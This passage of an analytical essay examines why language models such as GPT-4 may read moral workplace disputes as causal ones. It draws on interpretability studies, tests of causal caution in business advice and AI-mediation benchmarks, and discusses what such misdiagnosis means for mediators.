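Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for this machinery in 14 openly available models. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a few words, with one phrase describing something better than the other. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking the child, and one pair about prudence contrasts inspecting the tent before a camping trip with forgetting it. Other pairs concern etiquette, aesthetics or the use of evidence, and a control group describes things that go well or badly, such as a harvest,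 without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 pairs that the annotators rated as intended.

A model then had to continue a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". The researchers measured how strongly it favored positive words such as "right" over negative ones such as "wrong". They also tested which attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words, produced the judgment. To do this, they ran the worse phrase again but replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase. If the model's answer became more favorable, that head had contributed to the judgment.

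Liga and colleagues had used an earlier set of moral phrases to pick out ten heads in each model that seemed to produce moral judgments. Tests on the new pairs showed that these heads were not specifically moral. When the prompt ended in "morally", they accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence (a ratio of 1.00). Without that word, the shares were nearly the same (0.90). With "morally" in the prompt, removing the heads' contribution typically weakened a model's preference for the better phrase by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other evaluative pairs.

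The researchers also studied features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that a separate program learns to identify. Many features that had seemed to detect moral content mostly detected the word "morally". When a phrase about a nonmoral subject, such as a harvest, ended in that word, these features were 70% to 99% as active as they were for a moral phrase with the same ending. For moral phrases without the word, their activity fell to between 1% and 33% of its usual level.

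The models could still recognize a moral issue. Liga and colleagues also asked them to complete each phrase with what it was "a matter of", such as morality, safety or manners. Every model favored the annotators' category for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% by chance. The models could even distinguish between nearly identical acts. For example, driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt is mainly a moral matter, but leaving one's own unfastened is mainly a matter of prudence. A simple classifier could detect this difference from the models' internal activity in 90% of such cases.

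It is also doubtful that these results bear on the distinction between evaluations and causal beliefs, because all of the standards that Liga and colleagues compared are evaluative. A model that mistook unfairness for imprudence would be confusing two kinds of evaluation, both of which fall under the broad definition of a moral code. In the daycare test, raters must separate evaluations from causal beliefs, and Koçak and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do this.

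Confusing unfairness with imprudence might still affect individual items. A model that took Smith's complaint to be about good management would have little reason to agree that the managers disagree about what is "morally acceptable", as one of the proximate items puts it. The models in the study did sometimes mix up moral and prudential pairs, but they were fairly small models completing bits of text, so we can't assume that GPT-4 worked the same way when it answered a questionnaire. If a model did confuse the two in the daycare test, it should respond to a complaint about unfair spending much as it would to one about wasteful spending.

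### Causal claims in practical settings

The explanations so far mainly concern the low moral scores. The high causal scores might come from models making causal claims too readily when a question is about a business. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested for this in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each of its six scenarios described a correlation that was not enough to establish a cause. In one, employees took 40% less time to write reports after their company adopted AI, but other improvements in how they worked could have explained the change.

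Okumura wrote two versions of each scenario, one asking for an academic analysis and the other for management advice, and collected ten answers to each version from each model, or 480 in total. An answer counted as cautious if it mentioned a specific alternative explanation. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the academic answers were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of the management answers. In a second experiment, Okumura followed up the management answers by asking the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships". The share of cautious answers rose to between 73% and 100%, so the models could produce alternative explanations but usually left them out of management advice until asked to reconsider.

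This contrast probably overstates the effect of a business setting. The academic prompt also told the models to consider the data from the perspective of causal relationships, so the prompts differed in instructions as well as setting. The study had no human comparison, and a consultant preparing a proposal for a management meeting might leave out the same caveats. All the prompts were in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored every answer, including its own. Okumura scored 50 of the answers without seeing Claude's scores and agreed with them on 90%, but all 50 were one model's answers to the business prompt.

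Making a causal claim is different from attributing a causal disagreement to other people. A model might be too confident that daycare reduces absenteeism and still see that Wilson and Smith are arguing about fairness. The wording of the request also seems to matter. One of the business prompts asked only how the company should judge the matter, and three of the four models were cautious in all ten of their answers, while Gemini was cautious in four. Asking why two managers disagree is closer to asking for a judgment than to asking for a proposal, although a single scenario is weak evidence that the wording made the difference. If overconfidence about causes does affect how models explain disagreements, they should see more causal disagreement when asked how to settle a dispute than when asked only to explain it.

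Okumura suggests that training models to be helpful may suppress their caution. There is slight evidence from older models that such training can affect causal and moral judgments differently. Nie and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5, only the later of which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's preferences between answers. The later version seemed to agree with people more on causal judgments and less on moral ones. However, these judgments were about events in stories, and the comparison involves only one pair of models.

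A simpler version of this idea is that models assume office disputes are about consequences and don't revise that assumption enough when they read the conversation. People seem to start from the same assumption. Participants whom Koçak and colleagues told nothing about the managers' reasons gave an average causal score of 4.06 and a moral score of 3.43. Suppose a model started with those scores and moved only halfway toward the ones people gave after reading the moral conversation, which were 3.26 for causal and 3.54 for moral. Its scores would be 3.66 and about 3.49. As observed, the causal score would be higher than people's and the moral score lower, but the moral score would be lower by only 0.05.

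If this account is right, the sluggish model should also overestimate moral disagreement in the causal conversation, because its starting moral score of 3.43 is far above the 2.15 that people gave after reading that conversation. Koçak and colleagues' summary of their results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mentions no such error.

Models might also translate moral arguments into arguments about outcomes. After reading that the center would be unfair, a model might explain that childless employees would feel resentful and morale would suffer, and then rate the dispute as one about consequences. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) sorts the reasons that models give for moral choices into those based on outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and those based on duties, rights or fairness. Researchers could look for this translation by sorting models' written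 explanations of the managers' dispute in the same way. The study used a language model to do the sorting, but people would be preferable here because a model might make the same translation.

### The wording of the rating items

The questionnaire may also be partly at fault. On the proximate scale, the causal item that the managers "expect different consequences" from a daycare center is easy to accept once a conversation mentions any consequence. The moral version mentions one, Smith's prediction that the project will benefit only some of the employees. A rater can therefore agree with the item without finding a prediction that one manager makes and the other rejects.

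The moral item about whether offering daycare is "morally acceptable" is much more demanding, because Smith's complaint is narrower. A person will probably see that the item is meant to capture this sort of objection and agree anyway, but a model that compares the item more closely with the text may not.

This would explain why GPT-4's causal scores were too high and its moral scores too low, and why the gap was largest on the proximate scale. On the distal scale, the statement that the managers "have conflicting values" is about as vague as the statement that they disagree about the consequences of their proposals, so a careful reader has less reason to accept one and reject the other.

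The explanation is an inference from the wording of a few sample items, and no experiment directly supports it. People rated the same items and showed the same pattern on both scales, so the wording can matter only if GPT-4 read the items differently. A stricter reading also might not raise the causal score, because a very strict reader would notice that Wilson never disputes Smith's prediction and would reject the causal item too. The model would have to be strict enough to reject the moral item but not the causal one. This is plausible, because the mismatch in the moral item is easier to see, but it requires a fairly narrow range of strictness.

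Small changes to the test would show whether the wording matters. If it does, asking in the moral item whether the managers disagree about the fairness of spending company money on daycare should have moved GPT-4's moral score closer to people's. Having Smith say only that the project would be unfair, without mentioning who would benefit, should have lowered GPT-4's causal score more than people's. GPT-4 is no longer available, but later models with the same tendency should respond the same way.

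### Which explanations fit both ratings?

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the moral conversation if a model does not treat causal and moral disagreement as rivals.

| Possible explanation | Lower moral score? | Higher causal score? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values that speakers only imply | Yes | No |
| Overlooking moral points among practical details | Yes | No |
| Using shared machinery for all evaluations | Possibly, on items that mention morality | No |
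| Making causal claims too readily in business settings | No | Possibly |
| Assuming that office disputes are about consequences | Slightly | Yes |
| Translating moral arguments into outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading the rating items differently from people | Yes | Yes |

The last two explanations fit both ratings best, and only the last gives a clear reason for GPT-4's larger gap on the proximate scale. But these two also have the least evidence. The explanations with the most experimental support were tested on tasks that differ considerably from diagnosing a dispute, and some of the results count against a preference for causal explanations. For example, models found more moral appeals in German texts than people did.

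These explanations can all be true. GPT-4 might have treated the managers' dispute as one about consequences, given weight to a prediction in Smith's complaint that seemed to fit this reading, and then rated a moral item that didn't quite match what Smith had said. Each step would only need to have shifted its ratings a little, because people saw the dispute as only slightly more moral than causal.

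If the rating items mainly caused the result, GPT-4 may have understood the dispute about as well as people did but answered the questionnaire differently. A mediator who asked it to explain the disagreement in its own words might then have noticed nothing wrong. But if GPT-4 turned moral arguments into predictions about outcomes, it would have made the same mistake in its explanation, and probably in any advice it gave the managers.

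## What happens if a mediator misreads the source of a conflict?

A mediator who misreads a dispute is likely to offer the wrong kind of help. In *Decoding cultural conflicts*, Koçak and colleagues give two reasons for diagnosing a conflict first. Different conflicts may need different interventions, and some may be easier to resolve, so a mediator with limited time can deal with those first. They also point out that a diagnosis affects what people do next even if it is wrong.

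The natural remedy for a causal dispute is evidence, from a trial or from companies that already have a daycare center. In a moral dispute, the mediator has to work on the evaluations instead. One way is bargaining, where each side gives up something it cares about less. Another is reframing, where the mediator describes the issue in terms of a value both sides hold. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two neighbors, from Cyprus and Singapore, who have different ideas of what makes a good neighbor. The mediator turns their attention to the pleasant surroundings they both want.

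This pairing of sources with remedies is plausible, but Koçak and colleagues did not test it. They leave the question of when moral persuasion works better than an appeal to scientific analysis to future research. They did collect suggestions from laypeople in Study 2a, the earlier version of their second experiment. Mediation was a theme in the suggestions for every kind of conflict except the purely moral one, where participants apparently thought a mediator had least to offer.

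### Absenteeism data for a fairness objection

Suppose Smith objects to the daycare center because spending company funds on only some employees seems unfair. The mediator overestimates the disagreement about consequences, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, and looks for evidence. He finds that centers at similar companies have reduced parents' absences by a fifth, and shows Smith the figures.

Smith can accept all the figures and still object, because the objection never depended on the center failing to help parents. The figures may strengthen the objection, since a center that works well gives parents a larger benefit that other employees don't get. Wilson might conclude that Smith ignores evidence, while Smith might feel that nobody was listening.

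A mediator who had recognized the objection would have asked Smith what arrangement would be fair. The company could give every employee the same allowance, to spend on childcare or something else, or parents could pay the center's running costs. The managers could discuss either idea without knowing anything about absenteeism.

The figures could still help if they persuaded Smith that parents' colleagues would benefit too. But the mediator would need to present them as evidence about who benefits, which is hard to do without noticing that this is what bothers Smith.

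A mediator can also make the opposite mistake and take a causal disagreement for a moral one. Suppose Smith is worried only about legal liability, but the mediator sees a clash of values. The mediator may then negotiate a compromise, such as a smaller center, that leaves most of the liability in place, when a conversation with an insurer could have settled the matter. The mediator may also not try at all, since Koçak and colleagues conclude that observers who trace a conflict to moral codes may not think a resolution is worth attempting. They most want mediators to avoid this mistake, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to take moral disagreements for causal ones.

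### The case for treating a dispute as causal

Koçak and colleagues also suggest that mediators should sometimes steer a dispute toward causal questions. They propose focusing public debate on these questions before an issue becomes moralized. A second proposal, which they call "possibly more controversial", is to reframe conflicts of either kind as mainly about causality, perhaps when their source is unclear.

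Koçak and colleagues reason that people know they can examine cause and effect with evidence, so they may not turn a difference of opinion into a moral one. Even when the evidence isn't available, they can debate the question without anger or avoidance. But people tend to assume that their moral standards apply to everyone, so meeting someone who rejects them can feel like an affront. The researchers expect reframing to encourage people to try to resolve a conflict, but they don't promise that it will succeed.

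They made this proposal in 2023, about mediators in general, before they had tested any language model. If it is right, the models' error might sometimes be useful. A model that responded to a quarrel about fairness by asking how many people would use the center might keep the managers talking. But this is an inference from the 2023 paper, and it overlooks a difference between reframing a dispute and misreading it. A mediator who reframes on purpose has noticed the fairness objection, and only a mediator who has noticed it can return to it if the causal discussion doesn't resolve the dispute.

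People whose moral objections go unanswered may also feel dismissed. If Smith thinks that fairness binds everyone, a mediator who treats it as a side issue may cause the offense that the reframing was meant to prevent. Koçak and colleagues cite work by Skitka, Washburn and Carsel (2015) showing that people who base a preference on moral commitments are less tolerant of those who disagree, and avoid them. A mediator therefore has reason to keep a dispute from becoming moral, but also to take seriously any moral conviction that someone has already expressed. This makes the case for a causal framing stronger early on, before anyone has called something unfair.

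The evidence that moral disputes are more heated is mixed. Koçak and colleagues report that Brown, Vogel and Akben (2022) found that ethical conflicts at work were no more likely than task conflicts to create personal tension or occur alongside it. If so, framing a dispute as causal may do less to keep people calm than the proposal assumes.

No study found so far has had a mediator recast a moral dispute as a causal one and then asked the parties how they felt. Some evidence suggests that the mediator would be a poor judge of their reactions. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues arranged 98 online role-plays in which a participant with no special training mediated a dispute between a buyer and a seller over a purchase. The mediators generally rated their own performance higher than the buyers and sellers did. A mediator who overlooked an objection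 might therefore not notice that it still mattered.

A settlement can also hide the problem. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores acceptance and satisfaction separately, because a party may accept a solution and still feel emotionally unfulfilled. Lee and colleagues warn that a conciliatory remark may only be an attempt to save face or avoid further conflict. Smith might agree to the center just to end the meeting.

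### How hard do observers expect each conflict to be?

The argument for a causal framing is partly that moral differences are harder to resolve. Koçak and colleagues tested whether observers see them that way, and the results varied between studies.

In Study 1, participants read the daycare conversation and rated how likely the managers were to reach an agreement. The ratings hardly differed between the causal and moral conditions (F(1, 93) = 0.006, p = 0.936). However, the researchers had not designed the study to test this, and 95 participants were too few to rule out a difference of up to about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. Readers of the moral version also saw almost as much causal as moral disagreement, which would have made any difference between the conditions harder to detect.

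Study 2a avoided that problem by telling its 463 participants where the managers' views differed. Participants rated how hard it would be for the managers to agree, how much conflict they were experiencing, and how desirable it would be for them to work together again. Either kind of difference led to more pessimistic ratings than no difference, but the combined ratings did not show that moral differences were worse than causal ones (p = 0.55). On the individual ratings, causal differences had a stronger effect on how hard agreement seemed, while moral differences had a marginally stronger effect on how desirable future collaboration seemed (p = 0.09). The two did not differ in how much conflict participants perceived.

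The researchers then ran Study 2b, with 475 participants and several questions for each of four outcomes:

- whether the managers would reach an agreement
- whether there was tension in their relationship
- whether they would come to feel anger, contempt or disgust toward each other
- whether they would avoid working together in the future

Across the daycare and emissions topics, participants expected a purely moral difference between the managers to be worse than a purely causal one on all four outcomes, and the gaps were statistically significant. They expected the worst results when the managers differed in both ways. For the daycare topic alone, this moral-causal gap was significant only for avoidance. The other three gaps were in the same direction, but splitting the data by topic left only half the planned sample.

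The results are more consistent for future collaboration than for agreement.

| Study | Reaching an agreement | Working together again |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | No significant difference | Not reported |
| Study 2a | Causal difference seen as worse | Moral difference seen as marginally worse |
| Study 2b, both topics | Moral difference seen as worse | Moral difference seen as worse |
| Study 2b, daycare only | No significant difference | Moral difference seen as worse |

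A further analysis in Study 2b suggests why the source of a conflict might matter to observers. Participants also judged how open the managers thought their counterparts were to their ideas. The more openness participants perceived, the better they expected all four outcomes to be. Once the researchers controlled for perceived openness, the effects of causal and moral differences no longer differed significantly. Observers may therefore expect trouble from a moral conflict partly because they expect the people in it to stop listening. If they are right, a mediator who ignores a moral objection takes a considerable risk. But participants answered all these questions in the same survey, so the analysis can't show which judgment led to which.

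All of these results are observers' predictions about invented managers, not outcomes of real disputes, so they don't show that moral conflicts are harder to resolve. The predictions still matter, because people who expect a conflict to be hopeless may not try to resolve it.

Accurate predictions also would not show that reframing works, because participants compared managers who differed over consequences with managers who differed over values. To test reframing, researchers would have to compare two mediators facing the same moral dispute, only one of whom treats it as causal. Smith still thinks the center is unfair after the mediator shifts the discussion to its consequences.

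### Do tests of AI mediators measure diagnosis?

Most recent tests of AI mediators score a model on when it intervenes and what happens afterward. A model can do well on them without identifying whether a dispute is causal or moral.

Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, built 40 scenarios from real disputes, such as one over the closure of a hospital, and used language models to play the parties. They kept only scenarios in which the parties failed to agree in three out of three attempts without a mediator. They then created harder versions, for example by making the parties more emotional or adding a third party, and had eight models mediate. The main score, consensus gain, is the share of the remaining disagreement that a mediator removes:

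> consensus gain = (agreement with mediator − agreement without mediator) ÷ (1 − agreement without mediator) × 100

Agreement runs from 0 to 1, and consensus gain is the percentage of the gap to full agreement that a mediator closes, so raising agreement from 0.4 to 0.6 is a gain of 33. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 34.4. The models did worst in disputes inside organizations, which would include the daycare case, with an average of 16.6. These averages include the harder versions of the scenarios. On the original scenarios, the best model over three runs was Qwen3-235B, with a median of 55.8. The two proprietary models tested were small versions, and companies have released much stronger models since.

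Yun and colleagues also score how quickly a mediator responds when agreement falls, and how much agreement rises in the five turns after each intervention (consensus gain). They do not score whether the mediator understood the source of the dispute. They prompt the model to decide whether to intervene and then to write a helpful message, but not to explain why the parties disagree. A low consensus gain could therefore come from a wrong diagnosis, a tactless message or an unappealing proposal. Slow reactions are a less likely cause, because the two models with the best timing scores had the lowest consensus gains.

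A high score doesn't show that the mediator diagnosed the conflict correctly either. One issue in the hospital scenario is whether the operator's chief executive should publicly apologize for cutting services too early. A mediator could get the regulator to give up the apology in exchange for more funding without knowing why the regulator wanted an apology. Such trades may be easier in the scenarios than in life, because the scenarios represent each party's priorities as weights that add up to 100, while a real person who demands an apology on principle may refuse to trade it for anything.

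Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure whether the parties were satisfied or the process was fair. A model that disregarded Smith's objection and still got an agreement could score well on their benchmark.

The 1,661 simulated dialogues in *CC-MEDIATION* contain only conflicts over cultural values, so a model never has to decide whether a dispute concerns values or facts. Assuming that every dispute was moral would not lower its score. Lee and colleagues score whether the model intervenes at the right turn, how closely its message follows their mediation guidelines, and how far the other speaker then moves toward accepting cultural differences. When asked directly, six models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, picked the right turn in 11% to 36% of the dialogues, compared with about 17% by chance. Most of them favored early turns regardless of what the speakers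 had said.

One experiment by Lee and colleagues bears on whether a diagnosis leads to a better remedy. They labeled each speaker at the point of conflict as failing to see cultural differences, treating them as a threat, or playing them down. When the mediating models were given guidance for the speaker's attitude, speakers made more lasting progress with all six models. The gains were small, at 0.03 to 0.20 on a scale from −5 to 5, and other measures of the message's quality did not rise consistently. Models also played the speakers, so the effect on people could be quite different.

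The researchers also found that a model can represent the right diagnosis without acting on it. They examined the internal activity of three models just before each wrote its message. Even when the models had received no guidance, a simple classifier could identify the speaker's attitude from this activity about 95% of the time. Yet the messages often did not suit that attitude. Even with guidance, when Gemma-2-9B's messages contained wording typical of a particular strategy, 60% of them used wording meant for a different attitude. A model might likewise detect that Smith is objecting on grounds of fairness and still reply with absenteeism data.

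Hale and colleagues also compared a version of GPT-4 with novice human mediators. Both read recorded disputes between buyers and sellers, and decided when to step in and what to say. The researchers showed each of 106 raters one of 20 disputes with both interventions, without revealing which was GPT-4's. The raters preferred GPT-4's by 71 to 35. On ten-point scales, they rated it higher for making a resolution more likely (7.39 to 6.33), for its timing (7.66 to 6.96) and for its justification (7.50 to 6.63). The disputes had already ended, so neither intervention could affect them.

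GPT-4 had to give a reason for intervening, but the options were escalation, impasse, miscommunication and unreasonable demands. Miscommunication is the closest to a difference in beliefs, and none of the four specifically describes a difference in values. The researchers did not compare the reasons it chose with correct answers.

A tendency to underrate moral disagreement would also do little harm in this dispute, because Hale and colleagues designed the scenario so that the parties would argue over facts. The buyer believed he had ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey and received a generic one, while the seller believed the listing had never mentioned Bryant. GPT-4's good result here is therefore compatible with its weaker result on the daycare conversation, where the managers argued about fairness.

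In the 98 role-plays with live human mediators, Hale and colleagues had GPT-4o generate a message at each point where the mediator spoke. Disputes were less likely to end in impasse when the mediator's reasons for speaking matched GPT-4o's. This may mean that recognizing the problem correctly helps, but some disputes may have been easier both to understand and to settle. The buyers and sellers also felt better about the outcome, the process and their relationship when the reasons matched. The association was weaker and not statistically significant for how they felt about themselves, which includes whether they had kept to their principles. No language model mediated live in either study.

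Two other projects come closer to testing diagnosis. In one, Chen and colleagues simulated the mediation of 330 Chinese civil disputes and compared the points of contention a model identified with a human-checked list. This tests whether the model can identify what the parties disagree about, but not why they disagree. "Whether the company should pay for a daycare center" would be a correct answer for both versions of the managers' conversation. They also sort disputes by cause, into information conflicts, resource conflicts, misconduct, legal issues and external factors such as natural disasters. An information conflict resembles a difference in beliefs, but none of these main categories is specifically about values.

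Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) make judgment a separate step in mediating online conflicts, in which a model assesses how fair a conversation is and what emotions it involves. The model could give the same assessment to an angry exchange about legal liability and an angry one about fairness.
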